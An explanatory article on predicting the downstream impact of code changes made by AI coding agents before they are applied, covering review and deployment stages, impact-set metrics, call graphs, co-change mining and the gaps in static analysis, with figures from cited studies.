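# Estimating the downstream impact of AI-generated code changes before they are applied

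## What it means to predict the effects of a code change

Change impact analysis is the study of what a proposed change to a software system may affect. A change can be an edit to program code, configuration, or the files that define servers and networks. Programmers call it a diff, a commit or a pull request, depending on the tool. The functions, services, libraries and data stores in a large system rely on one another, so an edit in one place can cause a failure somewhere its author has never looked. A downstream component is a part that relies on the edited code. A regression is something that worked before a change and fails after it.

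The problem is much older than AI-generated code. *Impact Analysis* (Jönsson and Lindvall) traces the literature to a 1972 paper by Haney, which gave each pair of modules in a program a probability that a change in one would force a change in the other. The problem has taken a new form with coding agents, which are AI systems that edit a repository (a project's store of code), run tools and submit changes with little step-by-step human direction. According to *Software World Models* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026), such an agent typically causes damage by working inside one repository, checking its change with that repository's tests, and submitting a change that is correct there but breaks a service elsewhere. The paper calls this a silent break. Agents also increase the number of changes that someone has to check, as *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues,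 2026) reports from Meta.

### From proposal to deployment

Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy up its billing service, and the agent decides to rename a field in the service's responses from `cust` to `customer_id`. Several other services read that field. The edit goes through multiple steps before it reaches customers, and "before it is applied" means something different at each one.

At the start there is only a task and perhaps a plan. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes an agent that can research a repository and draw up a plan before it writes any code. A prediction made at this point, before the edit exists, can only be based on a description in words. Stopping here wastes almost no work. For major changes, which probably don't include renaming a field, Google Cloud requires engineers to write a design document that reliability and security experts must approve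 before work begins.

The agent next makes the edit on a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the shared code unchanged. It works in a temporary environment where it can run tests and linters, which check code for suspicious patterns. The exact text of the change now exists, and at this stage "before it is applied" means before it enters the shared code. The tests will very likely pass, because the agent will have updated them to expect the new name. By default, GitHub gives its agent access to only one repository, so the agent cannot see the services that read `cust`, and it cannot edit any other repository in the same run. However, a company can attach its own commands, called hooks, to set points in the agent's run. A hook could run an impact prediction and send the agent back to work before any person has seen the change.

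When the agent is done, it opens a pull request, which is a request to merge its branch into the shared code. This is the natural time to predict the change's effects, since the change is complete and nothing depends on it yet. At Google Cloud, automated tests run first, and then a human reviewer reads the change. For code used widely across the company, the tests cover the entire Google codebase. Meta adds a risk score at this step. Adams and colleagues describe a system that merges some low-scoring changes without a human reviewer and sends riskier ones to human reviewers. A rule that determines whether a change proceeds, waits or goes to a human is called a gate.

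After a merge, "before it is applied" means before the change reaches the live system, because merging does not yet expose customers to it. Google Cloud reruns the tests when a change is submitted and rejects it if any fail. It then runs larger tests on all code that recent changes affect directly or indirectly. If one of these fails, Google Cloud can often find and reverse the responsible change automatically.

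The last step is deployment, which large companies carry out as a staged release. Google Cloud updates the running copies of a service in waves, beginning with a few, and compares some updated copies, called canaries, with copies that still run the old version. If the canaries look unhealthy, the release pauses or rolls back. The whole process typically takes a week. The change has already taken effect on the canaries, so a prediction can protect only the copies that haven't been updated yet. Rolling back the code also doesn't undo all of its effects. For example, any records that the new billing service has written under the name `customer_id` will remain.

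As a change moves along the path, the evidence about it therefore improves, but stopping it takes more work. Google Cloud gives this as its reason for moving tests earlier, and the same reasoning applies to predictions, which can be made before a test environment exists.

### Impact sets and how to score them

The usual definition of change impact analysis comes from Arnold and Bohner's 1993 paper *Impact Analysis*, which gives the term two meanings, "identifying the potential consequences of a change" and working out what a programmer must modify to complete it. Bohner and Arnold's later version, which Jönsson and Lindvall quote, specifies that the estimate comes before the change is made and that the consequences include side effects and ripple effects. Side effects are unintended behaviours that the modification introduces. Ripple effects are effects on other parts of the system that result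 from its structure, so a programmer cannot avoid them and must account for them.

When an agent renames a field, predicting the effects can mean listing the files it still has to edit or listing the services that may malfunction once the new name is deployed. A check that decides whether a finished change can be applied needs the list of services.

Arnold and Bohner proposed judging an impact analysis by comparing its estimate with what happened. The predicted impact set contains every part of the program that the analysis predicts the change will affect. The actual impact set contains the parts that the change does affect when the program runs. Parts that appear only in the predicted set are false positives, or false alarms, and parts that appear only in the actual set are false negatives, or misses.

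Write P for the predicted set, A for the actual set, P ∩ A for the parts they share, and vertical bars for the number of parts in a set. Then:

Precision = |P ∩ A| / |P|

Recall = |P ∩ A| / |A|

F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of predicted effects that occur, and recall is the share of actual effects that the method predicted. A method can reach perfect recall by predicting that every change affects everything, but its precision will then be very low. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is low whenever either is low.

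*A Large-Scale Study of Call Graph-based Impact Prediction using Mutation Testing* (Musco, Monperrus and Preux, 2016) gives a small example. A program has a multiplication function, `mul`, and two functions that call it, `pow` and `op`. The power function, `pow`, calls `mul` directly. `op` calls it by reflection, which means the program works out which function to call while it is running, so a tool reading the source code finds no call. Each function has its own test. To predict which tests a change to `mul` will affect, a tool can use a call graph, a map of which functions call which others. Following the calls backwards from `mul` leads to the tests for `mul` and `pow`. When the tests are run after the change, the tests for `mul` and `op` fail.

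| Test | Predicted? | Fails when run? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `testMul` | yes | yes | correct |
| `testPow` | yes | no | false positive |
| `testOp` | no | yes | false negative |

The predicted and actual sets each have two members and share one, so precision, recall and F1 are all 1/2.

If the graph in the example contained the missing link from `op` to `mul`, the method would predict all three tests, with precision 2/3, recall 1 and F1 of 0.8. If the method instead predicted only `testMul`, F1 would still rise, from 0.5 to 0.67, because precision would be 1 and recall would remain 1/2. But the method would still miss the failure in `op`, and an engineer deciding whether to release the change would be no safer. Musco and colleagues therefore also report completeness, the share of changes for which the prediction misses nothing, and treat an overestimate as imperfect but safe. For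 a gate, completeness is often more useful than F1, since a single missed component can cause an outage.

Measured precision also depends on which changes are tested. Musco and colleagues made thousands of small artificial edits to Java programs and scored only those that caused at least one test to fail. That is reasonable for measuring recall, which is undefined when the actual set is empty, but it leaves out every harmless change, for which any predicted effect is a false alarm. The same method would have lower precision in everyday use, where many edits break nothing.

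Researchers also disagree about what belongs in the actual set. Arnold and Bohner include the objects that programmers modified to make the change. Musco and colleagues include failing tests, which can reveal only the failures that somebody thought to test for. Su and colleagues include whole components whose status changes when the edit runs. A method's F1 score under one definition is therefore a poor guide to its score under another.

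### Reach, breakage and harm

Predicting the effects of a code change can mean predicting its reach, its breakage, or its harm. Reach is everything the change may affect, meaning every element that depends directly or indirectly on the edited one. Breakage is what the change will cause to fail. Su and colleagues call the broken components the blast set and define it as the components that switch between working and broken when the change is run from a given state of the system. Harm is the chance of a production incident, a failure in a live system serious enough for the company to record it formally. Meta's Diff Risk Score, which Adams and colleagues describe, predicts harm. It assigns one number to each change and does not list the components that would be affected.

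In principle these targets are nested. A change can't break a component it doesn't reach, and an incident requires that something break or at least slow down badly. Predictions of them need not be nested, because a dependency graph can lack a real link, called a hidden dependency. In the multiplication example, `op` broke even though it was out of the change's reach according to the graph.

The targets also inform different decisions. Predicted reach helps determine which tests to run. Predicted breakage helps identify which downstream components the agent should repair or adapt before the change goes out. Predicted harm helps determine whether a person should review the change first. Problems arise when a company uses a prediction of one target as a prediction of another, and three cases show how much the targets can differ.

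A comment added to a payments file that hundreds of components depend on has an enormous reach in a graph that records dependencies between whole files. Yet the chance that it causes an incident is close to zero, because compilers ignore comments, with rare exceptions. In Go, for example, a comment at the top of a file can determine whether the compiler includes that file. A gate based only on the file's importance would still hold the change for review. Adams and colleagues note that the static checks at Meta work from metadata, file paths and thresholds and "cannot determine what a code change actually does". Meta therefore adds a language model that reads the edit itself and treats comment updates, among other kinds of change, as safe.

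The text of the edit is enough to predict the effect of the comment change, but not of the renamed billing field. Suppose every downstream service tolerates the new name, because it either ignores the field or accepts both spellings. The reach of the change still includes all of these services, but breakage is zero, so a method that predicts failure wherever there is a dependency has a precision of zero. Now suppose one service requires `cust`. The edit and the dependency graph are the same as before, so the method makes the same prediction, but this time a service fails.

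Su and colleagues regard this as a basic limit of the approach. Reachability marks everything connected to the edited element, so it cannot distinguish a consumer that tolerates a change from one that does not. The same limit applies to any predictor, however sophisticated, that has only the extracted graph and the change. If two systems look identical in that information but behave differently, the predictor must be wrong about at least one. To do better, a method needs information about how the consumers use the field, or it has to run them.

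Even the consumers' code may not be enough to predict the effect of an edit that changes a timeout, the length of time one component waits for another before giving up. In *Understanding Real-World Timeout Problems in Cloud Server Systems*, Dai, He and colleagues (2018) examined 156 timeout bugs in 11 widely used server systems and traced 38 of them to a wrongly configured value. In one of these, sessions between HBase, a distributed database, and ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates its machines, expired after one minute without contact. When the ZooKeeper server paused for longer than that to reclaim memory, all the sessions expired and the system failed. The developers raised the timeout to three minutes.

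An agent that shortened the limit from three minutes back to one would change one line. The call graph would stay the same, and every test without a long pause would pass. Whether anything breaks depends on conditions in the live system, and the harm depends on how often those conditions arise and what stops working when they do. The harm can be considerable, since 40% of the bugs that Dai and colleagues studied made all or part of a server unavailable.

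In *Timeout. Let's try this again. Tuning timeouts and retries at scale*, Ward (2020) describes a similar case at the video company Mux. A service waited too long for an optional helper system, while its own callers gave up after two seconds. When the helper stalled, requests failed and live streams broke off. Ward estimates that with a correct timeout, users would instead have had about one extra second of median delay.

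The HBase and Mux cases show that a single number can bring down a service, but the faulty value was already in place when each failure came, so they don't show how often editing such a number does so. As more direct evidence that tiny edits can do great damage, Jönsson and Lindvall cite some of the most expensive programming errors known in 1983, each of which involved changing one digit in a previously correct program.

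## How dependency graphs trace what a change may affect

A dependency graph represents the parts of a system as nodes, with edges running from each part to the parts it relies on. In a call graph, the nodes are functions and the edges are calls. Most tools build the graph from source code without running the program, which is called static analysis.

### Building a call graph

The tool first parses each source file into a syntax tree, a nested outline of the file's definitions and expressions. It then collects every function definition and call from the trees. Some tools also simplify the code. ArkAnalyzer (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), built for apps on the OpenHarmony mobile operating system, splits a nested call such as `x = funA(funB())` into two lines with one call each, so that later steps have fewer kinds of statement to handle.

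A call in the source is only a name, and a large project may have a dozen functions called `apply`, so a tool that builds a dependency graph has to work out which definition each call refers to. *Codebase-Memory* (Vogel, Meyer-Eschenbach and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool of the same name that tries six rules, each with a confidence score. If the file imports a module with a function of the right name, the edge gets a confidence of 0.95. A match in the same module gets 0.90, and a name that occurs only once in the whole project gets 0.75. A guess from similar spelling gets 0.40 at most. Vogel and colleagues estimate that the import and same-module rules settle about 80% of calls in well-structured projects, so roughly a fifth of the edges rest on weaker evidence.

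### Following the edges backwards

If `pow` calls `mul`, the edge runs from `pow` to `mul`, and a fault in `mul` can spread in the opposite direction. To find what a change may affect, a tool starts at the changed function and follows the edges backwards:

1. Mark the changed function and put it in a queue.
2. Take the next function, *f*, out of the queue.
3. Find every function that has an edge to *f*. Mark each one that has no mark yet and add it to the queue.
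4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the queue is empty.
5. Return the marked functions as the predicted impact set.

Marking visited functions keeps the search from running forever when functions call each other in a circle. The search uses each edge at most once, so its running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph. Functions enter the queue in order of their distance from the change, which gives a simple way to rank them.

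As with the comment in the payments file, the search returns the same callers whatever the edit does.

### What inheritance and shared fields add

A graph of plain calls leaves out some of the ways in which one function can affect another. This short Java program contains two of them:

```java
class Discount {
    int apply(int price) { return price; }
}
class MemberDiscount extends Discount {
    int apply(int price) { return price - 5; }
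}
class Basket {
    int total;
    void add(Discount d, int price) { total = total + d.apply(price); }
    int receipt() { return total; }
    int guestPrice(int price) { return new Discount().apply(price); }
}
```

Suppose an agent edits `apply` in `MemberDiscount`. The function `add` calls `apply` on a variable declared as a `Discount`. At runtime, that variable may hold a `MemberDiscount`, in which case Java runs the edited method. A basic call graph uses only the declared type, so it has an edge from `add` to `Discount.apply` but none to `MemberDiscount.apply`. The backward search therefore finds no callers of the edited method and predicts that the edit affects nothing else.

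Class hierarchy analysis adds edges for inheritance. In Musco and colleagues' version, an edge runs from each function in a parent class to every function that overrides it. Such an edge lets the search go from `MemberDiscount.apply` to `Discount.apply` and on to `add`. But the same edge also leads it to `guestPrice`, which is a false alarm because `guestPrice` always creates a plain `Discount` and can never run the edited code.

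The edit also affects `receipt`, because `receipt` returns the total that `add` computed, although neither function calls the other. Field analysis covers this case by giving each field its own node. Each function that reads a field gets an edge to it, and the field gets an edge to each function that writes it. The search then continues from `add` to `total` to `receipt`.

### How much the richer graphs help

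Musco and colleagues measured the effect of these additions on ten open-source Java projects totaling about 454,000 lines of code. They introduced small faults, called mutants, one at a time. Each mutant replaced a number with its absolute value, negated or slightly shifted a value, or swapped one arithmetic, comparison or logical operator for another. About 17,000 mutants made at least one test fail, and they scored the predictions for these mutants against the failing tests, as in the `mul` example.

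The study compared four call graphs. One came from JavaPDG, an existing research tool that does not resolve inherited functions correctly, and it often had no node for the faulty function. The other three were a basic call graph, the same graph with class hierarchy analysis, and a version with both class hierarchy and field analysis. On average, replacing JavaPDG's graph with the basic one raised completeness, the share of faults with no missed test, by about 20 percentage points. Class hierarchy analysis added about 15 more points, and field analysis about 5. Precision generally fell as the graph grew.

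The averages hide large differences between projects. These are the results for the absolute-value fault in Gson, which converts Java objects to and from the JSON text format, in JGit, a Java version of the Git version control system, and in Lang, a collection of general-purpose functions:

| Project | Graph | Precision | Recall | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gson | basic | 0.31 | 0.66 | 42% |
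| Gson | with class hierarchy | 0.13 | 0.97 | 96% |
| Gson | with hierarchy and fields | 0.11 | 0.98 | 97% |
| JGit | basic | 0.50 | 0.54 | 35% |
| JGit | with class hierarchy | 0.23 | 0.87 | 56% |
| JGit | with hierarchy and fields | 0.11 | 0.94 | 70% |
| Lang | basic | 0.68 | 0.94 | 92% |
| Lang | with class hierarchy | 0.64 | 0.98 | 95% |
| Lang | with hierarchy and fields | 0.56 | 0.99 | 96% |

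In Gson, adding class hierarchy raised recall from 0.66 to 0.97 but cut precision from 0.31 to 0.13, so on average about seven of every eight tests predicted to fail actually passed. In Lang, the same addition lowered precision very little, but recall had little room to improve. In JGit, the richest graph found 94% of the failing tests on average, yet it missed at least one for 30% of the faults. Musco and colleagues conclude that accuracy depends more on the project than on the kind of fault, so a company would have to measure precision and recall on its own code.

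The study judges the basic graph to be the best compromise because it had the highest F-score in 18 of the 50 combinations of project and fault type. But the Gson results favor including class hierarchy if the graph is used as a gate, which lets a change through when the graph predicts no effect on anything important. Including class hierarchy lowered the average F-score from 0.21 to 0.16 (the study averages F over the individual faults, so these scores can't be calculated from the averages in the table). It also reduced the share of faults with at least one missed test from 58% to 4%, which for a gate is probably worth many false alarms.

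Building and searching these graphs takes little time. The three graphs that Musco and colleagues built themselves took between 0.2 and 11 seconds per project to build, and a single prediction took 41 milliseconds or less on average. The test suites took between 2.7 seconds and almost six and a half minutes to run. In JGit, the richest graph took 6 seconds to build and 40 milliseconds to search, while the tests took 196 seconds. A tool could build that graph and make more than 4,000 predictions in the time of one test run.

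However, a seeded fault alters one expression inside one function and leaves the call graph unchanged, while an agent may edit several files at once, add or delete functions, and change what a function accepts or returns. The tool then has to rebuild part of the graph before starting its search from many nodes. The failing tests are also an imperfect record of each fault's effects. In Apache Commons IO, for instance, some tests failed because they ran in parallel and interfered with each other's files.

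### Finer and coarser graphs

A call graph treats each function as a single unit. A program dependence graph has a node for each statement, with an edge wherever one statement uses a value that another computes or determines whether another runs. Forward slicing collects every statement that depends on the changed one, directly or through others. Suppose an agent changes a line in `apply` that only writes a message to a log. Nothing else uses the message, so the slice contains nothing from the functions that call `apply`, whereas a search of the call graph would mark all of them as affected.

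The extra detail can take a long time to compute. JavaPDG builds a program dependence graph before it derives its call graph, and Musco and colleagues report that it needed 16 minutes for Spojo, the smallest project, with 3,371 lines, and more than 40 hours for JGit, whose tests finish in a little over three minutes. Other slicers may be far faster than this research tool, but at that speed it makes more sense to run the tests. Binkley and colleagues' observation-based slicing works without a graph. It deletes parts of the program, runs what is left and observes the result. Musco and colleagues consider it resource-demanding too, because it works on individual statements.

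Coarser graphs have the opposite problem of showing too little detail. Spojo has about 330 functions with 890 calls between them, but only 37 classes with 69 dependencies and 7 packages with 13 dependencies. In a package graph, an edit to one function counts as an edit to its whole package, and every test in an affected package is predicted to be affected. A graph of services is coarser still. The billing team can use it to see which other teams to warn about a change, but not which of their functions to check.

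### From one program to a whole system

Function calls stop at the boundary of a program. When a shipping service asks the billing service for an invoice, its code contains a web address and no call to any billing function. A system-level graph needs other kinds of edge, and tools can find many of them by matching names:

| Connection | How a tool can find it | Direction of the edges |
|---|---|---|
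| API call | match the requested address with the code that answers it | from the caller to the function that answers |
| Database schema | find table and column names in queries | from the reader to the column, and from the column to the writer |
| Event stream | match the topic names that services publish and subscribe to | from the subscriber to the topic, and from the topic to the publisher |
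| Configuration | find the names of settings in the code that loads them | from the reader to the setting |

Database columns and event streams work like the field `total` in the shopping basket. One service writes a value and another reads it later, although neither calls the other. Once the graph includes edges for these dependencies, the same backward search can start from a column or a setting as easily as from a function.

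Codebase-Memory has some of these connections. It matches web addresses for six programming frameworks and gives each resulting edge a confidence score. It also has edges for configuration and for asynchronous calls, in which the sender does not wait for an answer. It has no node type for database tables or columns, so an agent that renames a column cannot start a search from that column.

In the billing example, the API edges lead back from the function that returns invoices to every service that requests them, including services that never read the field `cust`. Excluding those services would require a separate node for each response field and a record of which services read it. Matching by name can also miss a connection, for example when a program builds an address at runtime.

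### Links from version history

A project's version history can reveal connections that its code does not show. If developers have often changed two files in the same commit, the files probably have something to do with each other. Co-change mining turns this observation into rules, which have two measures of strength. The support of a rule is the number of past commits that changed both files. Its confidence is:

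confidence(A → B) = commits that changed both A and B / commits that changed A

Suppose 20 commits have changed `invoice.py` and 12 of them also changed `email.html`. The rule that a change to `invoice.py` calls for a change to `email.html` has a support of 12 and a confidence of 0.6. If `email.html` has changed in 60 commits, the rule in the opposite direction has a confidence of only 0.2. A tool applies the rules that meet a minimum support and confidence. *Leveraging Data Mining Algorithms to Recommend Source Code Changes* (2023) reports that lower minimums produce more rules but increase run times.

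Tools that use commit history differ in which commits they count. *GitCF* (Kitabayashi and Kobayashi, 2026) describes an early tool, ROSE, that uses only past commits containing every file in the current change. As a result, ROSE often has nothing to recommend. A later tool, TARMAQ, uses the commits that overlap most with the current change. Both tools depend on a long history and can recommend little for a new file.

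Many co-change links have no counterpart in a call graph. Kitabayashi and Kobayashi cite a study of Apache projects by Oliva and colleagues, in which 91% of the pairs that changed together had no static dependency between them. In one case from their own data, a developer of the HBase database raised a library's version number in `pom.xml` but forgot to update `hbase-thrift/pom.xml`, which contained a rule restricting that version. Both files hold build settings and contain no functions, so a call graph would not link them. An existing co-change technique ranked the forgotten file seventh among its suggestions, while GitCF, which also compares the wording of commit messages and edits, ranked it second.

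Kitabayashi and Kobayashi tested GitCF on 543 changes in which a developer had left something out and a later commit supplied it. GitCF's first ten suggestions included at least one forgotten file in 40% of cases, compared with 32% for the best of the three older techniques. Every change in the test was incomplete, so the result does not show how often GitCF would raise a false alarm about a complete one.

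In *Caprese*, Tavakoli and Alimadadi (2026) compared co-change links from version history with the connections that appear when a program runs. They ran the tests of ten JavaScript server projects and recorded calls, events, timers and shared data. For 100 past changes, two people determined by hand which functions each change could affect. The tool then merged the suggestions from both sources into one ranking. Of the correct functions among the first 60 suggestions, 34.5% came only from version history, 42.9% only from the recorded runs, and 22.6% from both.

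The commit history revealed duplicated code, functions that depended on the same outside resource, and code that the tests never ran. Its false alarms came partly from commits that contained unrelated edits and from connections that no longer existed. The recorded runs were more precise among the first five suggestions (0.65 against 0.51 for history) but less precise among the first 60 (0.29 against 0.42). Merging the two lists increases coverage, but the merged ranking never had a higher average precision than the better of the two sources, so it doesn't solve the problem of which suggestions to check first. The figures for history are probably somewhat too high, because the tool could also use commits made after the change it was analysing.

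Co-change mining has two further limits when used in a gate. It predicts what else a programmer will probably edit, the second of Arnold and Bohner's two meanings of impact analysis, so it can miss a component that breaks without needing an edit itself. A commit also normally covers a single repository, so the usual method cannot find the cross-repository links where silent breaks occur, such as one between the billing service and a shipping service.

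### Supplying graphs to coding agents

Several tools now let coding agents query such graphs. Codebase-Memory offers one command that traces chains of calls and another that takes the agent's edits and returns what those edits may affect. *CodeNib* (2026) describes a similar tool. When an agent asks where the code uses something, the tool returns only short locations, because a popular function can have very many uses.

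*TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) handles long lists of tests by scoring each link between a test and the changed code. The score is 0.7 times a weight for the type of link plus 0.3 times a confidence value. A test that exercises the changed code directly has a weight of 0.95 and a confidence of 1, for a score of 0.965. A test that reaches it through one to three further calls scores about 0.66, and a test that only imports the changed file scores about 0.49. By default, the agent receives at most 50 tests. Alonso and colleagues chose the constants by judgement and adjusted them in trials, so the scores rank tests but are not probabilities of failure.

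A map of the code can help an agent find the right file without necessarily improving its changes. Sepidband, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Agents See Code?*, gave the coding agent Claude Code, running a small model from 2025, five kinds of map, including call graphs, import graphs and a combination of several types. In a test of finding the file responsible for a bug in the Linux kernel, the combined map raised the share of bugs with the right file among the agent's first ten guesses from 72% to 83%. In a test of repairing bugs, the agent succeeded on 44% to 51% of tasks with a map and 49% without one. In most of the repairs that failed only with a map, the agent found the right files but wrote a wrong fix.

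The kernel bugs also show that a single edge can determine whether the agent finds the fault. In one case the system froze while copying files to a network drive, and the fault lay two layers below the code where the symptom appeared. The agent reached it with the call graph but not with a plain text search. In another case a wireless card stopped responding when the computer went to sleep. The driver loaded its firmware by a route missing from the call graph, so the agent followed the existing edges to the wrong files, even though the text search had ranked the right file first.

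These experiments measure whether a graph helps an agent with its task, not whether the predicted impact sets are correct. Agents also appear to request impact sets rarely. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave agents CodeGraph, a popular graph tool with a command for analysing the impact of a change. The agents used CodeGraph in at least 74% of tasks, but mostly to read source code and look up names. Impact queries made up no more than 2.6% of the total in any group of tasks, and Claude Code made none.

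The tasks were bug fixes in single repositories, and the instructions recommended CodeGraph for finding code and tracing calls, so the agents had little reason to check for effects elsewhere. A company that wants an impact check on every change should probably run it from a hook instead of letting the agent decide.

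## What static analysis misses

A search of a dependency graph produces both misses and false alarms. Better tools reduce both errors, but there is an argument that no analysis of code alone can remove both. It has four premises:

1. No algorithm can determine exactly how every program will behave.
2. Source code does not always show which function a program will call, because the program may choose or create the function while it runs.
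3. Some couplings lie outside the code, in data, configuration, timing and load.
4. Two consumers, meaning components that use the thing being changed, can have the same dependency and react differently to the same change.

Each premise has a good reply, and the replies show which errors a company can avoid and what it has to give up to avoid them.

### Undecidability and over-approximation

In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. Continuing to work after the field is renamed is a property of this kind.

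No tool can always tell whether a consumer will break when the billing service renames `cust`. Suppose a consumer first runs Q, which can be any program unrelated to billing, and then reads `cust`. The rename breaks this consumer if Q finishes, but not if Q runs forever, because the consumer then never reads the missing field. A tool that always predicted the break correctly would therefore also determine whether Q finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

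Rice's theorem rules out a tool that is exactly right about every program, but not one that is right about most programs or one whose errors all go in the same direction. The standard response is therefore to over-approximate: when a tool cannot determine whether something can happen, it treats it as possible. An analysis is sound if it includes everything that could happen in any run. A sound call graph has a recall of 1, and undecidability reduces only its precision. For the consumer that runs Q, a sound tool would always warn of possible breakage.

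Type checkers work this way. *Breaking Bad?* (Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues, 2021) describes a release of the JavaServlet library that added one method to an interface, a list of methods that any class implementing it must provide. A class in the Spring framework implemented the old interface, so it would no longer compile against the new version. The compiler only has to check that every required method exists, not predict what the program will do, so it rejects the class even if no run would ever call the missing method.

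However, types describe only part of what consumers rely on. Ochoa and colleagues distinguish three kinds of compatibility. The compiler checks source compatibility, and Java checks binary compatibility when it links compiled programs, but only running the program can reveal behavioural compatibility. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a behavioural change from scikit-learn, a machine learning library. A new version changed the default value of one setting, and the accuracy of an unchanged client program went from 5% to 82%. Such a change could also lower accuracy. The program's types had not changed, and it raised no error. Chen and colleagues reviewed 97 studies of breaking changes and found that detection tools are accurate for changes in the form of an interface but cover few changes in behaviour.

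A contract between a library and its users could in principle cover behaviour too. The most common is semantic versioning, which allows breaking changes only in releases that raise the first part of the version number. In Ochoa and colleagues' data on Java libraries, 20.1% of the releases that promised compatibility contained a breaking change, even though the study counted only binary incompatibilities. The yearly share fell from 67.7% in 2005 to 16.0% in 2018. Under Hyrum's Law, which Chen and colleagues also discuss, every observable behaviour of a library, including its bugs, will eventually have a client that depends on it, and no contract lists all of those behaviours.

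### Calls that the source code does not name

A Java program can look up a class by name while it runs, which is a form of reflection. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph* (Rafieian, Hicks and Wei, 2026) describes a program that stores the name `"Target"` in a variable, passes the variable to `Class.forName`, creates an object of that class and calls its method `hello`. A human reader can easily follow this, but the analysis tool OPAL resolves the class only if its name is written directly in the call to `Class.forName`, so its call graph has no edge to `hello`.

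Similarly, the JavaScript expression `obj["My" + "Phone"]()` calls a function whose name the program builds from two pieces of text. JavaScript programs can also turn text into code while they run, in which case the source may not contain the called function at all.

*Automatic Root Cause Quantification for Missing Edges in JavaScript Call Graphs* (Chakraborty, Olivares and colleagues, 2022) measured how many calls such features hide in ten versions of the same to-do list application, most built with different web frameworks. Scripts exercised each version and ran at least 97% of the application's own statements in nine of the ten. The study compared the calls made during these runs with static call graphs from WALA, a widely used analysis library. It tested a pessimistic algorithm, which mostly ignores functions that the program passes from one place to another, and an optimistic one, which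 follows them.

On average, the pessimistic graph contained 37% of the observed calls and the optimistic graph 76%. Both figures include the improvement from adding descriptions of built-in functions that WALA lacked. Property names computed at runtime, as in the `MyPhone` example, caused 70% of the remaining gaps in the optimistic graph, and code created from text caused another 10%.

The optimistic graph had higher recall but low precision, below 5% in the version built with the React framework. On a larger application, an online shop used for testing security tools, the optimistic algorithm ran out of memory at 64 gigabytes, and the pessimistic one missed 15,060 calls made while the shop was loading. Chakraborty and colleagues do not claim that their figures hold for web applications in general.

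Much of the code in an Android app has no caller inside the app. For example, when an app calls `execute()` on a background task, Android then calls the app's `doInBackground` method. The app's code contains no call to `doInBackground`, so a tool must model Android's behavior to include this edge in the call graph.

Samhi, Just and colleagues (2024), in *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis*, ran 13 static analysis tools on a random sample of 1,000 apps. They also ran each app for five minutes with random taps and other inputs, and logged every method that executed. The comparison covers the 126 apps that every tool finished analyzing within an hour per run. On average, the tools missed 61% of the methods that executed, and even in the best case they missed at least 40%. In a typical app from the full sample, about one in six of the methods that executed had no caller in the app.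 If a call graph lacks such a method, it may also lack hundreds of others that the method calls.

More precise algorithms missed more methods. FlowDroid, a tool for finding data leaks, missed an average of 1,294 methods per app with class hierarchy analysis and 1,965 with SPARK, which tries harder to exclude impossible calls. This supports using the broader graph for a gate, as in the Gson example.

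The random inputs reached only 8% of the methods in an average app, so Samhi and colleagues regard their result as a lower bound. It is a lower bound on the number of missed methods, but the share missed could be lower in the code that never ran. Five minutes of random use runs a lot of start-up code, which Android and other frameworks call directly and static tools handle badly.

The most dangerous output for a gate is a verdict that a change cannot reach something important. *When Static Reachability Says No* (Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, 2026) checked such verdicts for two small Python programs. In asciinema, which records terminal sessions, the call graph from the tool Joern connected only 11 of 134 functions to the program's starting points. Of the 123 supposedly unreachable functions, 113 ran when the program was used, and the project's own test script alone ran 86 of them.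 In the other program, Sublist3r, 19 of 24 such verdicts were wrong.

The asciinema program stores the class for each of its commands as a value and calls it later, and Joern does not connect the two steps. Restoring four missing edges made 50 of the 113 functions reachable. Edge recall can therefore be a poor guide to how many components a search will miss, since one edge near the top of a program may lead to most of its code.

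These two programs are extreme cases. The researchers picked them because Joern's graphs differed from hand-drawn ones. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski also cite a test of 31 Java programs by Sui, Dietrich and colleagues, in which the median recall was 0.884. The hand-drawn graphs were unreliable too. In asciinema, both they and Joern's graphs showed 66 functions as unreachable, but 57 of those functions ran.

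### Filling the gaps

Most tools leave out the edge for a call they cannot resolve, and give no sign of the omission. A tool could also over-approximate here by assuming that the call may lead to any function, but then one such call near the top of a program would make nearly everything reachable, and the prediction would be useless. *Understanding and Analyzing Java Reflection* (2017) describes the choice as an unavoidable trade-off among soundness, precision and the size of program that a tool can handle.

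A static analysis tool is more useful if it reports where its call graph may be incomplete. Rafieian and colleagues compared the static call graphs of three Java tools with recorded runs and found 1,459 missed calls. An AI agent traced these calls to their causes and added a warning in the tool's code where each edge was lost. On programs not used to create them, the warnings flagged 74% to 92% of the gaps. A gate could treat a flagged area as unknown and send the change for testing or human review.

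Simpler signals work less well. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski tried a rule based on a function's name and the number of edges around it. It changed 62 of the 113 wrong verdicts in asciinema to "unknown", but none of the five about possible security flaws. The missing edges were several calls above those functions, so a rule based only on the function and its file cannot detect them.

A company can also rewrite the code so that a tool can follow it. A coding agent guided by Rafieian and colleagues' reports removed 30 of 47 problem patterns without breaking the programs.

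The remaining option is to record which calls a running system makes and add them to the graph. *Zero-Instrumentation Dependency Discovery for Guided Microservice Migration Using eBPF* (2026) describes a tool that watches network connections from within the operating system. In three minutes it found 32 connections among 20 services without reading their configuration. But the researchers had built the services themselves and sent them requests at a steady rate, and they report no evidence about rarely used connections. A monthly reporting job would probably not appear in a three-minute recording.

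Distributed tracing, which follows each request from service to service, has gaps wherever a service lacks the tracing software. *Retrofitting Service Dependency Discovery in Distributed Systems* (2025) cites drops of 38% to 44% in the number of requests a system can handle when tracing is complete. Traces also cannot include calls that the proposed change would add, because they record only past requests. Runtime traces therefore work best as an addition to the static graph, since each contains edges that the other lacks.

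### Couplings outside the code

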